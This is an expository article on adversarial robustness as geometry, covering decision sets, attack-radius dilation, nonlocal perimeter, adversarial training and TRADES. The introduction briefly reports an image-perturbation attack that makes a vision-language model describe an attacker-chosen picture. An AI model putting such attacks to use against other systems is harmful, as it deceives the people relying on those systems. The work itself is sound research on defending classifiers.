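# Adversarial Robustness as Geometry: Decision Sets, Fixed-Radius Attacks and Perimeter

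## What does an attack of radius epsilon do to a classifier's decision set?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph, or "malicious" or "harmless" to a file. Ordinary testing measures how often the classifier errs on unaltered inputs, while robustness testing first lets an adversary make the most harmful change to each input within a fixed limit.

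Research on this problem in neural networks goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer, found a tiny one for every sample they tried, and named the altered images adversarial examples. The network AlexNet classified every altered picture in one batch of photographs as "ostrich", although the typical change to a pixel was about 0.65% of the intensity range. In these experiments, the direction of a change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of the answers stayed correct. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*,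 accordingly defined adversarial examples as inputs formed by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

Current systems have the same weakness. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) made a recent vision-language model describe a picture the attacker chose instead of the one it was shown. This worked in 38% of attempts, without changing any pixel by more than 4/255 of the intensity range, or 1.6%. Defences make models more robust but less accurate on untouched images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust defended model labels 93.6% of untouched images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly, while the best ordinary model labels 99.5% of untouched images correctly.

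A classifier's labels divide the space of possible inputs into regions. An adversary who can move each input by at most epsilon pushes inputs across the borders between these regions. The damage depends on where the borders are and how much data lies near them.

### One set describes the classifier

An input made of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, so a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. The theory starts with two labels, 0 and 1, so a single set describes the whole classifier. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022) represents the classifier by a decision set $A$, whose points get label 1, while points in its complement $A^c$ get label 0. The decision boundary is the boundary of $A$, where the label changes.

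Each input is drawn at random and has a true label, 0 or 1. The density $\rho_0$ describes inputs with true label 0 and $\rho_1$ describes those with label 1, each weighted by how common its class is. For any region $S$, $\rho_0(S)$ is the probability that a random input has true label 0 and lies in $S$. The densities may overlap, since the same badly written digit may be a 1 on one occasion and a 7 on another.

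The classifier makes two kinds of mistake without any adversary: a class-0 point lies in $A$, or a class-1 point lies outside it. The standard risk adds the two probabilities:

$$R(A) = \rho_0(A) + \rho_1(A^c).$$

The standard risk is easy to minimize because each point contributes to it independently. A point $x$ adds $\rho_0(x)$ if it belongs to $A$ and $\rho_1(x)$ if it does not. The risk is therefore lowest when $A$ consists of the points where $\rho_1(x)$ exceeds $\rho_0(x)$. This set is the Bayes classifier. Where the two densities are equal, either label gives the same risk. Bungert and colleagues point out that this freedom is a possible source of fragility, since the standard risk does not penalize a ragged boundary there.

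### The attack enlarges both sets

Now let an adversary who knows $A$ replace each input $x$ by any point closer to it than $\varepsilon$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the attack radius; many papers call it the adversarial budget. The points within reach form a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. The true label stays with the original input, and the adversary succeeds if some point of the ball receives a different label from the classifier. (Other definitions of success exist; *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) compares several.)

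Take a class-0 point first. The classifier errs on the altered input when that input lies in $A$. So the adversary needs a point of $A$ inside the ball, and finds one exactly when the distance from $x$ to $A$ is less than $\varepsilon$. All points that satisfy this condition make up the dilation of $A$:

$$A^{\varepsilon} = \{x : \mathrm{dist}(x, A) < \varepsilon\}.$$

The class-0 points open to attack therefore have total probability $\rho_0(A^{\varepsilon})$. This includes the class-0 points in $A$, whose distance to $A$ is zero. The classifier already misclassifies these points, so the adversary doesn't need to move them.

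For a class-1 point the roles change over. The adversary needs a point of the complement within reach, so the vulnerable points are those in the dilation of $A^c$, with total probability $\rho_1((A^c)^{\varepsilon})$. The sum of the two terms is the adversarial risk, which Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, write as

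$$R_{\varepsilon}(A) = \rho_0(A^{\varepsilon}) + \rho_1((A^c)^{\varepsilon}).$$

The adversarial risk is the standard risk with both $A$ and its complement enlarged. Both sets grow because the adversary can move nearby class-0 points into $A$ and nearby class-1 points out of it. The enlarged sets overlap in a strip that reaches a distance $\varepsilon$ to either side of the decision boundary. Inside the strip, the adversary can make the classifier wrong whatever the input's true label; outside it, the adversary cannot change the classifier's answer. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) says that the operation "thickens" the boundary of a set by $\varepsilon$. The extra error comes entirely from this thickened boundary, which is why Bungert and colleagues could rewrite that error as $\varepsilon$ times a kind of perimeter.

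The formula also makes the best set harder to find than in the standard problem. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, stress that the best set cannot be found one point at a time, because the loss at $x$ depends on the labels throughout the ball around $x$. Adding a single point to $A$ leaves the standard risk unchanged when the data are continuous, because one point has probability zero. But the point's dilation is a full ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and every class-0 input in that ball becomes vulnerable.

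Papers differ on whether the adversary may move an input by exactly $\varepsilon$. Awasthi and colleagues allow it and use closed balls. Bungert and colleagues exclude it by using open balls, and *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) does the same. The reason is that dilation with open balls always produces an open set, whose probability is well defined. Dilation with closed balls can turn an ordinary (Borel) set into a non-Borel one, so the theory then needs a wider class of sets. For data with densities, the two conventions give the same risk because the points at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from a set have zero volume.

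### Dilation, erosion, opening and closing

Dilation belongs to a family of four operations from mathematical morphology, a branch of image analysis. Its counterpart is erosion, which keeps only the points of $A$ that lie at least $\varepsilon$ from the complement:

$$A^{-\varepsilon} = \{x : \mathrm{dist}(x, A^c) \ge \varepsilon\}.$$

If the decision set is a disc of radius 3 in the plane and the attack radius is 1, the dilation is a disc of radius 4, the erosion is a disc of radius 2, and the ring between them is the thickened boundary. A disc of radius 0.9 has an empty erosion because all its points are within distance 1 of the outside.

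A class-1 point keeps its correct label under attack if the whole ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it lies in $A$, which means that it belongs to the erosion $A^{-\varepsilon}$. The erosion of $A$ is the complement of the dilation of $A^c$, so the class-1 points that fail this condition are those in the dilation. Awasthi and colleagues call a classifier certifiably robust at a point when it gives one label to the whole ball around that point. No classifier that uses both labels can have this property everywhere, because the property fails at every point within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary.

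Opening is erosion followed by dilation, $(A^{-\varepsilon})^{\varepsilon}$. The result consists of all points in balls of radius $\varepsilon$ contained in $A$, so opening deletes any isolated speck narrower than $2\varepsilon$. Closing is dilation followed by erosion, $(A^{\varepsilon})^{-\varepsilon}$. It does the same to the complement, filling every hole in $A$ that is too small to hold a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. A set contains its opening and is contained in its closing. Opening a set doesn't change its erosion, and closing it doesn't change its dilation.

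Bungert and colleagues give an example in which closing and opening undo each other. Take two discs of radius $\varepsilon$ that touch at one point. Closing adds two small curved triangles, one above the point of contact and one below, because no ball of radius $\varepsilon$ fits into those corners from outside. Opening the new shape removes the triangles, because no such ball fits into them from inside either, and closing it again restores them.

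### The shape of the ball

All of this depends on how distance is measured. Most experiments use one of two measures. The $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate, and its ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is round. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change in any coordinate, and its ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is a square in the plane and a cube in higher dimensions, with side $2\varepsilon$. For images, an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 4/255 can change every pixel at once, each by up to 4 of the 255 steps of brightness.

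The usual test settings that Bunzel surveys are $\ell_\infty$ with radius 8/255 and $\ell_2$ with radius 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and $\ell_\infty$ with radius 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 settings allow different changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A corner of the $\ell_\infty$ cube, where every number has moved by 8/255, is at a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 from the original, far outside the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5. The $\ell_2$ ball contains images in which one number has moved by almost half the full range, which is far more than 8/255. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 numbers moves each by only about 2.3/255.

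The shape of a dilated set depends on the shape of the ball. A square with sides parallel to the axes grows into a larger square, with rounded corners under $\ell_2$ and sharp ones under $\ell_\infty$. Opening the original square rounds off its corners under $\ell_2$ but changes nothing except its boundary under $\ell_\infty$, so the shapes that these operations leave unchanged depend on the norm used for the attack.

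An $\ell_2$ attack shifts a flat boundary by $\varepsilon$, whatever its orientation. An $\ell_\infty$ attack shifts it by $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of its unit normal, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The $\ell_1$ norm appears because it is the dual norm of $\ell_\infty$, meaning that it gives the largest change in a linear function when its input moves by at most 1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If the boundary is perpendicular to a coordinate axis, the shift is $\varepsilon$. In the plane, a diagonal boundary shifts by about $1.41\varepsilon$. In 3,072 dimensions, the shift can reach about $55\varepsilon$ because the effects of small changes to many coordinates add up.

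High dimension also lets small Euclidean perturbations change the label that at least some networks assign. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with random weights. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a typical input $x$ with $d$ coordinates has a point with the opposite label at a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, and that a single step of gradient descent finds such a point. Relative to the length of the input, this distance shrinks as $d$ grows. The theorem applies to networks before training and guarantees nothing about trained ones.

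### An example on a line

On a line, all these distances are the same, and we can do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose the two classes are equally common, class 0 follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and class 1 follows the same curve centred at +1. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) treats normal distributions on a line as one of its basic cases.

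The density of class 1 exceeds that of class 0 to the right of zero, so the Bayes classifier has $A = (0, \infty)$. It misclassifies a class-0 point that lies more than one standard deviation above its mean, which happens with probability 0.159. By symmetry, it misclassifies a class-1 point with the same probability. The standard risk is the average of these two probabilities, which is also 0.159.

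With an attack radius of 0.5, the dilation of $A$ is everything to the right of −0.5, and the dilation of its complement is everything to the left of 0.5. A class-0 point is vulnerable if it lies at least half a standard deviation above its mean, which has probability 0.309. The probability is the same for class 1, so the adversarial risk is 0.309, nearly twice the standard risk. Class-0 points between −0.5 and 0 and class-1 points between 0 and 0.5 contribute equally to the increase of 0.150. At radius 1 the dilations reach the two means, and the adversary can cause errors on half of all inputs, the same error rate as random guessing.

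A small change to the decision set $A$ shows how its shape affects adversarial risk. Adding the single point −2 leaves the standard risk at 0.159 but raises the adversarial risk at radius 0.5 from 0.309 to 0.429. The increase occurs because the dilation of $A$ now also includes the interval from −2.5 to −1.5, and class-0 points in that interval make up 12.1% of all inputs. Opening the set removes the added point and returns the adversarial risk to 0.309.

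### Training against the adversary

Adversarial training tries to build a classifier that does well under attack by attacking it during training. Its standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They write $\theta$ for the parameters of a network, $L$ for a loss that measures how wrong its answer is, and $\delta$ for the change that the adversary makes, and pose the problem

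$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, such as an $\ell_\infty$ ball, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs $x$ with labels $y$. The inner maximum is the attack: for the present network, find the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training: choose the parameters for which even this worst loss is small on average.

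Neither half can be solved exactly for a real network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner problem by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss and pulls the result back into the permitted ball. They then trained the network on the altered inputs. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, a record at the time. A low worst-case loss would guarantee safety from every permitted attack, but gradient descent finds only a high-loss point in the ball, not necessarily the worst one.

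The geometric theory changes this problem in two ways. First, it replaces the smooth loss with one that is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, so the average worst loss becomes exactly the adversarial risk $R_{\varepsilon}(A)$. Practitioners use smooth substitutes because minimizing this 0-1 loss directly is computationally intractable, as Awasthi and colleagues note. Second, Bungert and colleagues replace the parameters $\theta$ with the set $A$, which can be any measurable subset of the input space, including sets that no network of a given size could represent.

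Minimizing adversarial risk over all sets separates the effects of the data and the attack radius from those of the network's design. The minimum is a lower bound for every classifier, so any risk above it comes from the network's architecture, its training procedure or a shortage of data. However, practical training methods may be unable to find the best set, and a theorem about that set need not describe the boundary of any network in use.

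## Why does the adversary's gain count as a perimeter?

The adversary's gain is the adversarial risk minus the standard risk. It is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly without an attack but incorrectly under attack. These inputs all lie in a strip along the decision boundary, and the mass of a thin strip is roughly its width times the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data there. Dividing the gain by the width $\varepsilon$ therefore gives a quantity that behaves like a length, or like a surface area in higher dimensions.

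### The exact identity

The proof takes one subtraction. The dilation $A^{\varepsilon}$ contains $A$, so $\rho_0(A^{\varepsilon}) - \rho_0(A)$ is the class-0 mass of the outer strip, the points outside $A$ that lie closer to it than $\varepsilon$. In the same way, $\rho_1((A^c)^{\varepsilon}) - \rho_1(A^c)$ is the class-1 mass of the inner strip, the points of $A$ that lie closer than $\varepsilon$ to the complement. Bungert and colleagues add the two masses, divide by $\varepsilon$, and call the result a nonlocal perimeter:

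$$\mathrm{Per}_{\varepsilon}(A) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big[\rho_0\big(\{x \in A^c : \mathrm{dist}(x,A) < \varepsilon\}\big) + \rho_1\big(\{x \in A : \mathrm{dist}(x,A^c) < \varepsilon\}\big)\Big].$$

The adversarial risk then splits into two parts:

$$R_{\varepsilon}(A) = R(A) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_{\varepsilon}(A).$$

This identity is exact for every Borel set $A$, every attack radius $\varepsilon$ and every way of measuring distance, and it holds for finite samples as well as smooth densities. The perimeter is called "nonlocal" because its value depends on the data up to a distance $\varepsilon$ from the boundary, while an ordinary perimeter depends only on the boundary itself.

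Minimizing adversarial risk is therefore the same problem as minimizing standard risk plus a penalty on the boundary, which statisticians call a regularizer. Earlier results of this kind were more limited. In linear regression, training against an adversary who may shift the whole data distribution amounts to penalizing the size of the weights. For neural networks, researchers mostly kept only the leading effect of a small $\varepsilon$, a penalty on the gradient of the loss. Bungert and colleagues avoid this approximation by letting $A$ be any measurable set, so their identity does not by itself provide a way to train a network.

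### Why each strip has its own density

The outer strip contains inputs of both classes, but only those of class 0 enter the formula. The classifier labels the whole outer strip 0, so it already misclassifies the class-1 inputs there, and the standard risk includes them. It labels the inner strip 1, so only the class-1 inputs there enter the formula. The gain therefore consists only of inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, and it cannot exceed $1 - R(A)$.

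The nonlocal perimeter of a set generally differs from that of its complement, although the two sets share a boundary. For example, for the two bell curves with means −1 and +1, the Bayes classifier assigns label 1 to everything to the right of zero. A classifier with the same threshold and the labels reversed has the same boundary but a different nonlocal perimeter.

| Attack radius | Gain divided by radius, Bayes classifier | Gain divided by radius, labels reversed |
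|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.184 |
| 0.1 | 0.254 | 0.230 |
| 0.01 | 0.243 | 0.241 |
| limit at 0 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

The reversed classifier is no more robust in any useful sense. It errs on 84.1% of inputs before the attack, so the adversary has few correct answers to change near the threshold. For the Bayes classifier, each strip extends from the threshold towards the mean of its own class, where that class is denser, so the ratio grows with the radius. As the radius shrinks, both columns tend to 0.242, the total density $\rho_0 + \rho_1$ at the threshold. On a line, the boundary of this decision set is a single point, weighted by the density of the data there.

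### From a strip to a surface area

Geometers have long measured surfaces by thickening them. The Minkowski content of a set $S$ in $d$-dimensional space is the limit

$$\mathcal{M}(S) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x : \mathrm{dist}(x,S) \le \varepsilon\}}{2\varepsilon},$$

where the divisor is $2\varepsilon$ because the strip extends by $\varepsilon$ to either side. For a smooth closed curve in the plane the limit is its length. If both class densities are replaced by the constant 1/2, the nonlocal perimeter becomes exactly this quotient, with $S$ the boundary of $A$.

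For a disc of radius 1, we don't need the limit. The ring outside the circle has area $\pi(1+\varepsilon)^2 - \pi = 2\pi\varepsilon + \pi\varepsilon^2$, and the ring inside has area $\pi - \pi(1-\varepsilon)^2 = 2\pi\varepsilon - \pi\varepsilon^2$. They add up to $4\pi\varepsilon$, and dividing by $2\varepsilon$ gives the circumference, $2\pi$, for every $\varepsilon$ up to 1.

The outer ring is a case of the Steiner formula. For a convex set $E$ in the plane with perimeter $P$,

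$$\mathrm{area}(E^{\varepsilon}) = \mathrm{area}(E) + P\varepsilon + \pi\varepsilon^2.$$

A convex polygon shows where the terms come from. Dilation adds a rectangle of width $\varepsilon$ along each side, and these rectangles have total area $P\varepsilon$. It also adds a circular sector at each corner, and the sectors fit together into one full disc. Chambolle, Lisini and Lussardi (2012) recall the general version in *A Remark on the Anisotropic Outer Minkowski content*. The volume of a dilated convex body in $n$ dimensions is a polynomial of degree $n$ in $\varepsilon$, and the coefficient of $\varepsilon$ is the surface area.

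Corners spoil the cancellation that makes the disc exact. For a square of side 1, the outer strip has area $4\varepsilon + \pi\varepsilon^2$ and the inner strip $4\varepsilon - 4\varepsilon^2$, so the quotient is about $4 - 0.43\varepsilon$, slightly less than the perimeter. Unequal densities spoil it too. If $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are constant near the unit disc, its nonlocal perimeter is

$$2\pi(\rho_0 + \rho_1) + \pi\varepsilon(\rho_0 - \rho_1).$$

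The first term is the circumference times the total density. The second comes from the curvature of the circle, which makes the outer ring larger than the inner one.

For a smooth boundary, continuous densities and Euclidean attacks, the leading term is always the boundary's surface area, with each piece weighted by $\rho_0 + \rho_1$. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, make the limit rigorous and extend it to densities with jumps, where the weight is more complicated.

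The quotient resembles surface area less as the radius grows. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1, the strip around the unit circle covers the whole disc, and the quotient becomes $\pi(1+\varepsilon)^2/(2\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 10$ this is about three times the circumference, and most of it comes from the volume of the attack ball. *Minimizers for nonlocal perimeters of Minkowski type* (Cesaroni, Dipierro and colleagues, 2017) describes the unweighted functional as an interpolation between perimeter and volume. Whether a radius is large depends on the shape. For a disc of radius 0.01, volume already dominates at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

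The two notions also differ for very rough boundaries. The Koch snowflake is a bounded region whose boundary has infinite length, but the strip of width $\varepsilon$ along the boundary has finite area. Its nonlocal perimeter is therefore finite at every positive radius, and an adversary with a fixed radius does only limited damage to a classifier with this boundary.

### What the functional shares with ordinary perimeter

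Resemblance in the limit would be a weak reason for the name if the functional behaved quite differently at a fixed radius. Some of the shared properties are immediate. It is never negative, and it is zero for the empty set and for the whole space, which correspond to classifiers that give every input the same label. The property on which Bungert and colleagues rest the name is submodularity. For any two sets $A$ and $B$,

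$$\mathrm{Per}_{\varepsilon}(A \cup B) + \mathrm{Per}_{\varepsilon}(A \cap B) \le \mathrm{Per}_{\varepsilon}(A) + \mathrm{Per}_{\varepsilon}(B).$$

The same rule holds for ordinary perimeter. Two unit squares that share a side each have perimeter 4. Their union has perimeter 6, and their intersection is a segment, which has no area and therefore perimeter 0. The total falls from 8 to 6 because the shared side is not part of the union's boundary.

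We can check the inequality for the nonlocal version one input at a time. Take a class-0 input $x$ and the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it. If the ball meets $A \cap B$, it meets both $A$ and $B$, so $x$ counts twice on each side. If the ball meets the union but not the intersection, $x$ counts once on the left and at least once on the right. If it meets $A$ and $B$ in different places, $x$ counts twice on the right and the inequality is strict. For example, $x$ might lie in a narrow channel between two islands labelled 1, where the adversary can push it onto either island. The same argument with complements covers class 1. The standard risk contributes equally to both sides, so the whole adversarial risk is submodular.

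Cesaroni and colleagues prove further parallels with ordinary perimeter for the unweighted, Euclidean version. Among all sets of a given volume, balls have the least nonlocal perimeter, and any other minimizer differs from a ball only by a set of zero volume. The proof uses the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a lower bound on the volume of a dilated set. Half-spaces are minimizers in that no change confined to a bounded region lowers their perimeter, just as no local change shortens a straight line. *Isoperimetric problems for a nonlocal perimeter of Minkowski type* (Cesaroni, 2017) adds a quantitative version of the result for balls.

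The nonlocal perimeter lacks other properties of ordinary perimeter that matter for the theory of robust classifiers. If a sequence of sets in a bounded region has bounded ordinary perimeters, some subsequence converges to a set. Bounded nonlocal perimeters don't guarantee this. As the cells of a checkerboard on a unit square shrink, its ordinary perimeter grows without bound. But once the cells are small compared with $\varepsilon$, the strip covers the whole square, so the nonlocal perimeter cannot grow any further. The checkerboards average out to a uniform grey and do not converge to a set. A proof that a best robust classifier exists must therefore deal with sequences that have no limiting set.

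Changing a set by zero volume also leaves its ordinary perimeter the same, but it can change the value of the formula above, as the added point at −2 showed. Bungert and colleagues therefore define a second version, which is the smallest value the formula gives among all sets that differ from $A$ only by a negligible set. The least achievable adversarial risk is the same with either version.

### From sets to scores

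Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 before they choose a label. The coarea formula extends a perimeter from sets to such functions. Slice the score $u$ at every height $t$, measure the perimeter of the set where $u$ is at least $t$, and add up the results:

$$\mathrm{TV}_{\varepsilon}(u) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \mathrm{Per}_{\varepsilon}(\{u \ge t\})\,dt.$$

The outcome is a total variation. For ordinary perimeter, the same recipe gives the integral of the length of the gradient. For the nonlocal perimeter, Bungert and colleagues show that it gives

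$$\mathrm{TV}_{\varepsilon}(u) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int \Big(\sup_{B_{\varepsilon}(x)} u - u(x)\Big)\,d\rho_0(x) + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int \Big(u(x) - \inf_{B_{\varepsilon}(x)} u\Big)\,d\rho_1(x),$$

where $B_{\varepsilon}(x)$ is the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. The first integral measures how far the adversary can raise the score of class-0 inputs, and the second how far it can lower the score of class-1 inputs.

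Suppose the score on the line is 0 to the left of −1, 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 to the right of 1. Slices at heights up to 1/2 give the half-line to the right of −1, and higher slices give the half-line to the right of 1. The total variation is the average of the two half-lines' perimeters. With the two bell curves and radius 0.5, both perimeters are 0.236 by symmetry, so the total variation is also 0.236.

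Because the perimeter is submodular, this total variation is a convex function of $u$, so the total variation of a weighted average of two scores is at most the same weighted average of their total variations. In a convex problem, every local minimum is a global minimum, and minimizing over scores gives the same minimum value as minimizing over sets.

### The precedent in image denoising

This mathematics grew up in image processing. The Rudin–Osher–Fatemi model, which Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, set beside adversarial training, cleans a noisy image $f$ by minimizing

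$$\frac{1}{2}\int |u - f|^2\,dx + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(u).$$

The first term keeps the result $u$ close to the image, and the second penalizes variation. Noise varies everywhere, so its penalty is large, while the penalty for an object's edge is only the edge's length times the jump in brightness. The model can therefore remove noise without blurring every edge.

Denoising a black-and-white image can be posed geometrically as finding, for a given shape $\Omega$, the set $A$ that minimizes the area where $A$ and $\Omega$ differ plus $\lambda$ times the perimeter of $A$. Adversarial training takes the same form when the classes do not overlap. Let $\Omega$ contain all class-1 data and no class-0 data. The standard risk of $A$ is then the mass of data on which $A$ and $\Omega$ differ. Bungert and colleagues obtain the denoising problem with data mass in place of area, nonlocal perimeter in place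 of ordinary perimeter, and $\varepsilon$ in place of $\lambda$.

A disc shows how close the correspondence is. In the imaging problem, keeping a disc of radius $r$ adds $2\pi\lambda r$ to the objective and deleting it adds its area, $\pi r^2$, so deletion is better when $r$ is less than $2\lambda$. Now suppose class-1 data fill the disc evenly and class-0 data of the same density surround it. If $r$ exceeds $2\varepsilon$, the best concentric disc to label 1 has radius $r - \varepsilon$. The adversary cannot push any class-0 input into this smaller disc, and the class-1 inputs within $r - 2\varepsilon$ of the centre are safe. If $r$ is less than $2\varepsilon$, the classifier does best to label everything 0. Both problems therefore remove small regions, and the cut-off is the same when $\varepsilon = \lambda$.

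Image researchers had also used strips of fixed width before the link to adversaries was known. Barchiesi, Kang and colleagues, in *A Variational Model for Infinite Perimeter Segmentations*, wanted to separate objects from their background without smoothing away ragged outlines. They replaced the length of the outline with the area of its $\varepsilon$-neighbourhood. An isolated speck of noise still adds at least the area of a disc, $\pi\varepsilon^2$, so the model removes it. A wiggle much finer than $\varepsilon$ on the outline of a large object adds almost nothing, because the wiggly outline has nearly the same neighbourhood as the smooth one. *A Non-Local Mean Curvature Flow and its semi-implicit time-discrete approximation* (2012) treats the width as a parameter that selects a scale. The functional acts like ordinary perimeter on smooth boundaries much larger than the width, and fluctuations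 much smaller than the width barely change it.

For classifiers too, a low nonlocal perimeter is little evidence that the decision boundary is smooth at scales far below the attack radius. The imaging model has separate parameters for the width of the strip and the weight of the penalty, but in adversarial risk $\varepsilon$ sets both, so a stronger penalty always comes with a coarser scale.

Imaging also supplies algorithms based on a dual formula for the ordinary total variation, which expresses it as a maximum of simple linear expressions in $u$. Fast denoising methods alternate between improving $u$ and improving the maximizer. Bungert and Schmitt derive such a formula for the adversarial total variation. The largest value of a continuous score in a ball equals the largest average of the score over all probability distributions on the ball. The maximizer is therefore a rule that assigns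 to every input $x$ a distribution over the points within reach. Bungert and Schmitt call this rule a random walk, and it also describes an adversary who may randomize the attack. The formula replaces a quantity that is awkward to differentiate with one that is linear in the score. They present it as a first step towards treating the optimization problem rigorously, and do not yet offer a training method.

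### The attack norm sets the price of each direction

So far a piece of boundary has cost the same whichever way it faces, which is true only of Euclidean attacks. Under another norm, the width of the strip, and with it the gain, is multiplied by $\|n\|_*$, the dual norm of the boundary's unit normal $n$. For smooth boundaries and continuous densities, the perimeter at small radius is approximately

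$$\int_{\partial A} (\rho_0 + \rho_1)\,\|n\|_*\,dS,$$

where $dS$ is ordinary surface area.

Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, an edge in the plane whose normal makes an angle $\theta$ with the horizontal axis therefore adds $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$ to the perimeter per unit of length. This factor ranges from 1 for an edge parallel to an axis to $\sqrt{2}$ for a diagonal one, and in $d$ dimensions it can reach $\sqrt{d}$. Under $\ell_1$ attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, the factor is the largest absolute coordinate of the unit normal. In the plane, it is smallest for diagonal edges, at about 0.71.

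Weighting the boundary by its direction changes which shapes have the smallest perimeter for a given area. Compare a disc and an axis-parallel square, both of area $\pi$. Under Euclidean attacks, the disc has perimeter 6.28 and the square 7.09. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the square's weighted perimeter is still 7.09, but the disc's is 8, because most of its boundary runs at an angle to the axes. For a unit square under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the outer strip has area $4\varepsilon + 4\varepsilon^2$ and the inner strip $4\varepsilon - 4\varepsilon^2$. The $\varepsilon^2$ terms cancel when the areas are added, so the total divided by $2\varepsilon$ is exactly 4 for every radius up to 1/2. Morris and colleagues adapt the notion of a regular boundary to the type of attack, and for $\ell_\infty$ attacks their definition admits certain polygons.

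Chambolle and colleagues proved the unweighted formula for any convex attack shape with the origin in its interior, including those that are not balls of a norm. Their theorem covers every set for which the one-sided Euclidean strip gives the correct perimeter, which allows corners and many rougher boundaries. They expected the converse, that the formula implies this Euclidean condition, only for smooth, strictly curved attack shapes, which excludes the $\ell_\infty$ cube. *Existence of Anisotropic Minkowski Content* (2025) shows that, for a set whose closure lies inside the domain, the formula holds either for every attack shape in the theorem or for none of them.

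For a linear classifier with weight vector $w$, the factor under $\ell_\infty$ attacks is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. This is 1 for a rule that uses only one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image and about 55 for a rule that weights them all equally. The second rule may still be better. The factor multiplies the density of data at the boundary, and the second rule's boundary may run through a region where data are far more than 55 times as sparse. That rule may also have a much lower standard risk.

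### The same split in TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) divided the error under attack into the same two parts in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, three years before the perimeter identity. They call the standard risk "natural error" and define the "boundary error" as the probability that an input is correctly classified but lies within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. Apart from the treatment of points at distance exactly $\varepsilon$, the boundary error is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_{\varepsilon}(A)$. They wanted a quantity that a training procedure could reduce, and did not study it as a perimeter.

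Their example of a conflict between the two parts can be read geometrically. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates between stripes of width $\varepsilon$. The Bayes classifier follows the stripes and makes no natural errors, but every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that answers 1 everywhere errs on half of the inputs, and an attack can't raise that error because the classifier has no boundary. The striped classifier has a nonlocal perimeter of $1/\varepsilon$, the largest value possible, and the constant classifier has a perimeter of zero.

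The training method, TRADES, replaces both parts with smooth substitutes. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score, positive for one label and negative for the other, let $y$ be the true label, written as +1 or −1, and let $\phi$ be a smooth loss that is large for negative arguments. TRADES minimizes the average of

$$\phi(f(x)\,y) + \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

The first term in TRADES rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second compares the network's scores for the altered and original inputs, without using the true label. TRADES therefore also penalizes inputs near the boundary that the network already gets wrong, and the two strips are no longer weighted by separate class densities. For the bell curves at radius 0.5, about 24% of inputs lie in the two strips together, but only 15% are correctly labelled inputs that the adversary can gain.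 The second term is only an upper bound on the boundary error.

The parameter $\lambda$ also departs from the identity, which gives the perimeter the fixed weight $\varepsilon$. In the striped example, a very large $\lambda$ gives the Bayes classifier and a very small one gives the constant classifier. Being able to choose $\lambda$ proved useful in practice. Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% accuracy under attack in a setting where the earlier defences they compared reached at most about 47%, and their entry won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against roughly 2,000 submissions.

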